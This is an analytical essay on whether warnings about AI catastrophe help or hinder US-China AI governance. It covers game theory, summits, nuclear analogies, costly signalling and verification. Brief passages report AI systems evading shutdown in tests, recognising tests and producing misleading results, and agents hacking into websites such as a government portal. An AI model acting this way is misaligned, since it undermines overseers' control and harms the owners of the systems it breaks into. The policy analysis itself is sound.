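- *Below 2 per cent*, racing is always better. At 1 per cent both states race and end up with 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by pacing. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*.
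- *Between 2 and 4 per cent*, each state does best by doing the opposite of the other. Each wants the other to slow down while it keeps going, which is what Ma Jihua accused the American AI companies of wanting.
- *Above 4 per cent*, pacing is always better, and neither state has a reason to break an agreement to pace.

Now suppose that one state believed the probability was 1 per cent and hears a warning that it is 10 per cent. It gives the warning a weight *w*, from 0 if it ignores the warning to 1 if it believes it completely:

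new belief = 1% + 9% × *w*

The new belief passes 4 per cent when *w* is more than one third, so the listener can be quite sceptical and still decide to pace.

Suppose next that the offer to pace comes with export controls, which halve what the listener gets from mutual pacing, from 3 to 1.5. If the rival paces, the listener now does better by pacing than by racing only if 1.5 is more than 5 − 50*p*, which requires *p* to be above 7 per cent and *w* above two thirds. A listener who gives the warning a weight of one half would pace without the controls but race with them. The controls may also lower *w*, because they give the listener a reason to think the warning is a pretext.

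### What the example leaves out

In this example, a warning that nobody believes neither helps nor harms, because the listener keeps its estimate at 1 per cent and races, as it would have done anyway. Only the controls do harm. To defend Guo's claim that words alone disrupt governance, someone would have to identify something the calculation leaves out.

This leaves out that a warning can change how much the listener values winning. If AI is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, it may also be powerful enough to win a war. Suppose the warning persuades the listener that racing alone is worth 8 instead of 5. If the rival paces and there are no export controls, pacing then beats racing only when *p* is above 10 per cent. A listener who fully believed the warning would be indifferent between the two, and one with any doubt would race.

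In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can develop AI faster by neglecting safety, and found that teams take more risks the more they mind another team winning. Warnings about China's AI increase this hostility among Americans, and Chinese warnings about American dominance increase it in China.

Some of the example's other omissions make cooperation look harder than it is. Its two states choose only once, while real governments can watch each other for years and answer a breach with one of their own, which can sustain restraint even when racing would bring a short-term advantage. But the example assumes that a state can see whether its rival is pacing, and a government could hide a training run. It also treats each country as a single decision-maker, although the American treasury and commerce departments disagreed openly about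 chips in November 2026.

### After the warnings of 2023

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. The statement on extinction followed on 30 May. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at it very carefully, and about a week later he announced an international summit on AI safety. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed at Bletchley Park in November refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The warnings' influence is fairly easy to see here, because the host had responded to them in public and the declaration includes their main idea.

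China signed even though the United States had tightened its chip controls two weeks earlier. Signing required little of China, so it is not evidence that China would have accepted limits on its laboratories under the same conditions.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed later that month to hold government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no second round before Biden left office. In November 2024, however, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

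The UN General Assembly also adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, one drafted by the United States and one by China, and each government supported the other's. Both resolutions dealt more with the safe use of AI and access to it than with extinction. The warnings of 2023 evidently did not prevent the two governments from agreeing on a text.

### After the warnings of September 2026

The American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about AI when Trump visited Beijing in May, four months before Amodei's essay. The South China Morning Post reported Guo's confirmation a few days later. DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the new channels as uncertain. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful and thought the visit had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks on strategy.

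Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), citing China's commerce ministry, reports that the first exchange took place in the United States in September, as part of the regular trade consultations. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* adds that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Scott Bessent led it. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the exchange on 21 September, a week after Guo's remark about threat narratives and two days before Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council.

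The warnings had their most prominent audience at the Security Council session, but the United States and China produced a more concrete result. According to the Chinese account in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump in Washington that they could continue the dialogue and together prevent the misuse of AI. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for incidents.

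Nobody had yet settled what the US-China incident channel was for. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define "incident". The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the word would cover a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be on each end of the channel.

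Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, described the problem that such a channel could solve. OpenAI's agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If agents like these got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, the affected government might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack. This is a security dilemma in which neither government has chosen to act, and a telephone call between them could help.

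Chinese commentators drew similar conclusions. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, proposed that the two sides agree on what counts as a major risk and when a model is seriously out of control. It also proposed rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that does not report them. The post described the prospects for cooperation as better than a few months earlier. An account this close to the state would have had good reason to complain if the September warnings had harmed the talks.

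When asked on 28 September whether the dialogue with Washington was enough for global governance, Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel but said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after the San Francisco declaration and the new American chip rule. The declaration's ten signatories had defined the technologies they wanted to protect partly by the advantage "hostile actors" could gain from them, as Tseng (2026) reports in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*. Fear of a rival had helped the ten governments agree with one another, but it had also given that rival a grievance just before the summit.

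The summit went ahead, and Xi broke with custom by meeting Trump at the airport. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control at all times. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

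Bessent gave the most specific account the next day. According to AsiaOne, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence). In the same interview, he said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first wording would rule out a drone that picks its own targets in a skirmish, but the second might allow it.

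*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Global Times' account does not mention military decisions and that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The presidents may have done little more than extend the principle that Biden and Xi had accepted for nuclear weapons.

Trump's own statements were mixed. Despite his speech against global regulation, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that he said at a press conference on 20 November that they would create some joint safety mechanisms. He also said at the press conference that he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, because exporting advanced chips had helped other countries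 catch up.

Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" in the interview where he announced the agreement, and said the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. So even a warning aimed at China can coincide with a modest agreement with it.

The economist Guo Shan thought that the chance of AI safety talks had probably shrunk by then, but she did not blame the warnings. She told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had exposed a fight inside the American government, and that Beijing did not know whom to talk to. Trump's party had also just lost both houses of Congress, which made his promises less credible.

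The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN. In a column published on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Gilad Abiri (2026) said the two governments should discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Agreeing on such requirements would be harder than agreeing to report accidents, because they could delay a product.

### Why the order of events proves little

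An agreement that follows a warning might have happened without it. Nobody can know what would have happened in September 2026 without Amodei's essay, so the best available method is to look for other causes and for evidence that the warning influenced what governments did.

The dialogue and the incident channel may have had causes other than alarm. The dialogue dates from May, and the summits in Washington and Shenzhen would probably have taken place whatever AI executives wrote. The attack on Hugging Face in July could have caused both the warnings and the incident channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP, according to The Straits Times, that Trump's confidence in America's lead gave him more freedom to approve talks.

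The evidence that the warnings had an influence is strongest for Bletchley. It is weaker for the incident channel, which deals with the kind of accident that Amodei described, because American officials had proposed an alert system before the Washington summit in response to actual accidents. The evidence is weaker still for the Shenzhen principle, since an agreement about human control of weapons already existed.

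The same caution applies to the claim that alarm makes agreement harder. Beijing might have accepted more in September if Amodei had never called a Chinese lead a grave danger, but around the Shenzhen summit Chinese officials complained about chips and exclusive groups, which are matters of policy. Alarm may still matter if it helps to produce those policies.

A more serious difficulty is that everything the two governments have agreed to so far demands little of them. A state can accept a telephone line from a rival it distrusts, and might do so without believing that AI is especially dangerous. The claim that alarm makes agreement harder matters most for burdensome limits on frontier models, and no government has yet accepted any from a rival. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

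### The Baruch Plan

Scholars of AI governance have looked for better evidence in the history of nuclear weapons. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, studies the first attempt to control these weapons.

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, beginning with uranium mines. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to avoid punishment. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working.

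Five days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban and destroy the bombs first and arrange controls afterwards. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never came into force, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Two cities had been destroyed, so nobody could seriously call the danger imaginary. Accepting the danger was not enough for agreement, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop work on a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. As with the export controls in the worked example, restraint was worth much less to the state that was behind. Amodei's plan has a similar weakness, since the democracies would keep their lead and their chip controls while they negotiated with China.

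Zaidi and Dafoe found that radical proposals to control an extremely dangerous technology can win broad support, but that the support may be shallow or cynical. Public opinion could push governments towards cooperation, though the public knew little and politicians could manipulate it. Secrecy probably did harm. These findings suggest that fear can lead governments to consider an ambitious proposal without making them willing to accept the sacrifices it requires.

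The failure of one plan to control nuclear weapons doesn't show what a fairer plan would have achieved. Stalin badly wanted a bomb and might have refused any terms. The comparison with AI is also loose, because inspectors can guard a uranium mine, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights can copy them again.

### When fear helped and when it did harm

Fear seems to have helped countries reach agreement after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. Urgent messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive, so the two governments set up a direct line the following June. In August, after years of public worry about radioactive fallout in milk and children's teeth, they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

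The treaty was possible partly because each side could detect such tests from a distance. The governments left out underground tests because they could not agree on the inspections that a ban would have required. Fear had made agreement possible between two rivals, but China refused to sign. It denounced the treaty as a fraud that protected the existing nuclear powers, and tested its first bomb in 1964.

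Warnings that a rival is ahead have a worse record. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new “arms races”* (2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl describe two cases in which Americans raced a rival that was much weaker than they feared. Scientists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared a German one, but the German project had fallen far behind by 1942. In the late 1950s, politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but the Soviets had only a handful of missiles that could reach America. The United States went on to build about a thousand missiles of one type, the Minuteman.

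Those warnings were wrong about the size of the Soviet arsenal, not about the danger of nuclear weapons. A scientist who said in 1958 that nuclear war would be a catastrophe was right, and that message gave both governments a reason to negotiate. The false claim that the Soviet Union had far more missiles than the United States gave the Americans a reason to build more, which then gave the Soviets a reason to do the same.

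The protection of the ozone layer shows that a warning can lead to international agreement when the countries that issue it also help pay for the response. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut the chemicals responsible. China and India joined only in 1991 and 1992, after richer countries had set up a fund to help poorer ones switch to substitutes. The fund made restraint more worthwhile for industrialising countries, whereas the export controls in the worked example made it less so. But refrigerators work well with safer chemicals, and frontier AI has no similarly cheap substitute, so a comparable offer to China would cost the United States much more.

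## What would make a warning believable to a rival government?

A rival government is more likely to believe a warning when the speaker does something an insincere speaker would avoid, or when the warning comes from people with no stake in the rivalry. Amodei's essay gave a reader in Beijing little reason of either kind to believe its warning. He asked for chip controls at once and left talks with China until last. His one immediate concession, letting evaluators into Anthropic, would not hinder someone who wanted to contain China.

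### Why talk is cheap

Political scientists call a statement *cheap talk* when it costs the speaker nothing to make. A government that wants peace will say so, but so will one that is planning an attack, because its victim may then neglect to arm. A *costly signal* is an action that a sincere speaker can afford and an insincere one cannot:

cost to a sincere speaker < value of being believed < cost to an insincere speaker

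Suppose being believed is worth 10 to an AI company (all figures here are invented). Publishing an essay costs 1 whether or not the company is honest, so either kind would publish one. Opening its records to hostile auditors costs an honest company 4 but costs a company that made up its evidence 30, so only the honest company would do it. If the audit cost both companies 8, both would agree to it, so a high cost alone does not make a warning believable.

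*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two classic ways for leaders to make a signal believable. They can *tie their hands* with a public commitment that their own voters will punish them for breaking, or *sink costs* by paying in advance, for example to mobilise troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Fearon also noted as a puzzle that the logic that rules out bluffing does not seem to work in some real cases.

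Good intentions are often harder to signal than resolve. A government can show resolve by buying weapons it wanted anyway, but to show good intentions it usually has to give up something useful. A sincere government may decide that the sacrifice is too great, so a missing signal does not prove bad faith.

Kai Quek of the University of Hong Kong added two mechanisms. *Instalment costs* fall due later, and *reducible costs* are incurred at the start but can be recovered through later behaviour. A deposit that inspectors return to a company that keeps its promise would be a reducible cost. Only a company that means to keep the promise would expect its money back. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* summarises experiments in which all four mechanisms made a signal more credible when the costs were high, but reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

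Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, shows that an adversary's words alone can change how a state sees its intentions. One reason may be that hostile words, unlike friendly ones, risk provoking the other state, which he notes may arm, look for allies or strike first if it feels threatened. That would help explain why Chinese commentators paid more attention to Amodei's "grave danger" than to his invitation to negotiate.

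### Four steps that would cost something

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four mechanisms to AI. It counts public commitments to test models as tied hands, investment in testing facilities as a sunk cost, and ongoing checks on how data centres use their chips as an instalment cost. Its example of a reducible cost is investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

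A company that lets in outside evaluators cannot easily shut them out later, because they can complain publicly. Their access would make it harder for Anthropic to invent or hide a danger. But it would not address the suspicion that America wants to keep China behind, and Beijing may not trust evaluators whom an American company chooses and pays. Evaluators from a neutral country would be more convincing, but the company would then have to worry about more people learning its secrets.

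A company that pauses alone loses sales, so the pause is a sign of sincerity, though a weaker one if an accident forced it, as in OpenAI's case. But a foreign government would see only that no new model had appeared and could not tell whether training had continued in secret. The pause also would not reveal much about the company's own government. CSET warns that companies and their home states can have different aims, and that officials may misread signals when they lack context.

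Publishing incidents exposes a company to lawsuits and embarrassment, and it also gives outsiders facts they can check. If a company reports that its agents broke into a particular platform, the platform's owners can confirm it, so even someone who distrusts the company can believe the report. Too much detail could help other attackers, so the company might have to withhold the method until the owners have fixed the weakness.

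Of the four steps, only *giving up a measure that hurts the rival* directly answers the charge of containment. One example would be licensing some chips to Chinese companies that accept outside testing. This would defeat the purpose of someone whose real aim is to keep China behind, but would be a smaller loss to someone who mainly fears losing control of AI.

People who sincerely fear both accidents and the Chinese army would probably refuse to make this concession, so their refusal would not show that their talk of safety is a pretext. Beijing might also see little value in a licence that the next administration could cancel. Delivered chips would be a firmer concession because Washington could not take them back, which is also a good reason for Washington to hesitate.

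CSET notes that signals sent together can reinforce or contradict one another. To a Chinese reader, at least, Amodei's offer to cooperate and his request for a chip ban contradicted each other. CSET also warns that American talk of "democratic AI" can drive away partners who do not share the values it expresses, and can invite charges of hypocrisy.

Beijing also has to make its warnings believable to Washington. A binding rule that delayed the release of a leading Chinese model would do more than another speech to convince Washington that Beijing worries about loss of control over AI.

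### Scientists who do not answer to one government

The forty members of the UN's scientific panel come from 37 countries and include two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian. They serve three-year terms and are independent of any government, institution or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes their mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political".

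The panel makes no policy recommendations. Yoshua Bengio told reporters that recommendations would politicise the panel's work, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. His co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said that leaving them out made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

The members nevertheless concluded that the gap between what AI can do and people's ability to manage its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes. They also wrote that, in laboratory tests, AI systems had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that leading systems were getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results.

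Ressa said that forty people who have to agree "don't drift toward the most alarming claim", and that the report reflects the minimum level of their concern. The report represents a broad consensus, though no member has to endorse every point. Still, two Chinese scientists would be unlikely to sign a text designed to hold China back, so its findings should count for more in Beijing than the same findings from an American company.

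The Chinese state news agency Xinhua treated the panel's warning as ordinary news, relaying Bengio's comments about catastrophic harm in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Ten weeks later, it used the word "fear-mongering" in its English reports on Guo's remark. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who is speaking, because Amodei, unlike Bengio, had also called a Chinese lead a danger.

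A consensus report includes only what forty people can accept, so it is unlikely to settle whether a swarm of agents could seize the internet within a year. A government could therefore agree with the whole report and still call Amodei's forecast exaggerated.

The panel also found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and that institutions able to do so independently are "embryonic". Its members probably get much of their evidence from the companies that build the models, or from testers to whom those companies give access, so the commercial version of the motive claim could still be partly right.

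American officials who fear global governance have a different reason for distrust. When Secretary-General António Guterres presented the report, he told governments "do not wait" and warned that they would lose influence if AI advanced without shared rules. He then left the room out of respect for the panel's independence. Someone like Michael Kratsios would see a UN leader going straight from a scientific report to a call for shared rules as confirmation of the drift he complained about.

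The *International AI Safety Report* is older and has a different structure. Britain commissioned it at Bletchley Park. Its science ministry, DSIT, published the interim version in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the page for DSIT's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Thirty governments, including those of the United States and China, nominated members of an advisory panel, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD. Bengio, the report's chair, and its writers had the final say over the text.

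The 2025 report openly describes disagreements among experts, including on loss of control. Some think it implausible, others think it likely, and a third group considers it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. A reader who suspects alarmism can therefore see that the sceptics were consulted.

Bengio leads both bodies and has long warned about catastrophic risk, so their agreement is worth less than agreement between two unconnected groups would be. But he has to persuade colleagues and advisers from many countries, and some Chinese scholars already rely on the safety report. In her essay in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian uses the report's findings on cyberattacks and biological risks to argue for talks between China and the United States. She is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which carries out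 research for the Chinese foreign ministry.

### What unofficial talks have agreed

Diplomats call talks between scholars and retired officials *track two*, to distinguish them from talks between governments. The fourteen rounds of these talks between Tsinghua and Brookings have produced a joint interim report, and each side has also published three glossaries of AI terms. The glossaries aren't binding, but they help Chinese and American officials find out whether they mean the same thing by "loss of control".

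Xiao says that Chinese and American experts in such talks have discussed loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks, and that many have very similar worries despite their political differences. She took part in these talks, so she may be inclined to think well of them. The scholars who attend are probably also more cooperative than their governments.

One of her co-authors, Qi Haotian of Peking University, has a practical proposal for the official incident channel. He thinks governments should use it only to establish whether a dangerous anomaly is real and still spreading, and should leave the question of blame for later. Each side would send a short form giving:

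- the time of the incident and the sectors affected
- how confident the government is about the source, and any signs of disguise
- what it has done to stop the incident from spreading.

A government could fill in this form without admitting fault. It could still lie, but much of what it wrote could be checked against the damage on the other side.

The *International Dialogues on AI Safety* bring together leading scientists, mainly from China and the West. These scientists have publicly agreed on more than the Tsinghua–Brookings participants have. The signatories of their statements include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the computer scientist who helps lead China's AI safety association.

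In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In Venice that September, they called for agreements on preparing for emergencies, a requirement that developers show their most capable models are safe, and joint research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to set red lines that other countries could verify.

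Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed both the 2023 letter that asked for a pause and the statement on extinction, according to MIRI. A Chinese scientist who signs such warnings can hardly be accused of wanting to contain China. For a Chinese official who wants to know whether the danger is an American invention, Zeng's opinion is therefore better evidence than Amodei's.

None of these scientists can stop a company from training a model, and the organisers invite people who already take the danger seriously. Their statements are also far from policy. By September 2026, Amodei was reporting that AI did a growing share of the work of building its successors, and no government had turned the red line on self-improvement into a law with agreed tests.

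### Safety research that rivals could share

A government may believe a warning and still refuse to work with a rival on the danger. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four risks a government would have to weigh. Joint work might make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival more than the government itself, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a *backdoor* (a hidden way into a system).

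Safety research can have these effects because it often improves models in other ways. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Testers also look for prompts that draw out a model's most dangerous abilities, and a rival could learn valuable prompting techniques from them through joint testing. One such technique, telling a model to "think step by step", greatly improved performance on many tasks.

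Bucknall and colleagues compared four kinds of joint work.

| Kind of work | What could go wrong | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of verification | Inspectors learn about chips and security systems, or a rival builds in a way to fake compliance | Check only facts that both sides already know, and develop the tools in public |
| Common protocols, such as a definition of an AI incident | A state pushes for standards that suit its own companies | Write down existing knowledge and avoid details of national security |
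| Shared infrastructure | A rival uses the computers for other purposes or plants a backdoor | Share testing software that reveals little about national systems |
| Joint evaluations | A rival learns how to get dangerous abilities out of a model | Begin with less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased content |

They think cooperation is easier on verification and protocols. As a precedent for sharing safety technology, they cite the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

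Such help would also make an American warning more believable, because a government that wanted only to keep China behind would have little reason to help Chinese laboratories protect their model weights from theft. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint standards for this protection, under which each laboratory would keep its own security measures secret.

The researchers based their conclusions on reasoning about the risks and did not try to measure the benefits of each kind of work. The safest subjects may also be the least useful. For example, two governments could spend years comparing tests for biased answers and learn nothing about whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Several of the researchers also have a professional interest in dialogue, including Saad Siddiqui, who works at the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues.

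### Checking a limit without trusting the other side

A limit on frontier models would need *verification*, a way to check that each state is keeping its promise rather than taking its word for it. Computing power is probably the most promising thing to measure, because training a frontier model takes large data centres full of specialised chips. Inspectors could visit the data centres, devices attached to the chips could record how much work they do, and spot checks on chip shipments could reveal diversions. Bucknall and colleagues say that methods for verifying computing power are still at an early stage and would have to resist physical tampering.

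Inspection can put the inspected state at risk. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states often fail to agree because any monitoring thorough enough to reveal cheating would also expose military secrets. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, offers a partial solution. The aircraft carry only approved sensors with a resolution fixed in advance, and the host country can inspect them before take-off. Similarly, a device in a data centre could report the total amount of computing used but nothing about the model.

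Verification does not have to catch every breach. A state that thinks only of its own advantage will cheat when:

chance of escaping detection × gain from cheating > chance of detection × loss if caught

If a government would gain 10 by cheating and lose 30 by being caught, inspectors need more than a 25 per cent chance of detecting it to deter it. These figures are invented, and the required chance depends heavily on the gain from cheating. If the government believes a secret training run would let it dominate the world, and so values success at 970, inspectors need more than a 97 per cent chance. Talk of a decisive victory in AI therefore makes a limit harder to enforce, even if the inspectors and their equipment stay the same.

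Critics also object that any such regime would favour the countries that are already ahead. The UN panel cites estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. If both countries froze or halved their computing power, America would keep its five-to-one advantage. But if both accepted a ceiling at China's present level, America would have to switch off four-fifths of its capacity and China none. The objection therefore holds for a freeze but not for a common ceiling, which an American government would find much harder to accept.

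Countries with no frontier companies have a further complaint. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report, Yao (2026) argues against "a closed rule system defined by a small number of countries". If Washington and Beijing inspected only each other, their arrangement would fit that description, and every other country would have to trust the results. Yao wants cooperation with developing countries to include tools for evaluating safety. Inspectors from those countries would make it harder for the two powers to hide a breach they both preferred to ignore, but most of them would first need years of training and access to the models.
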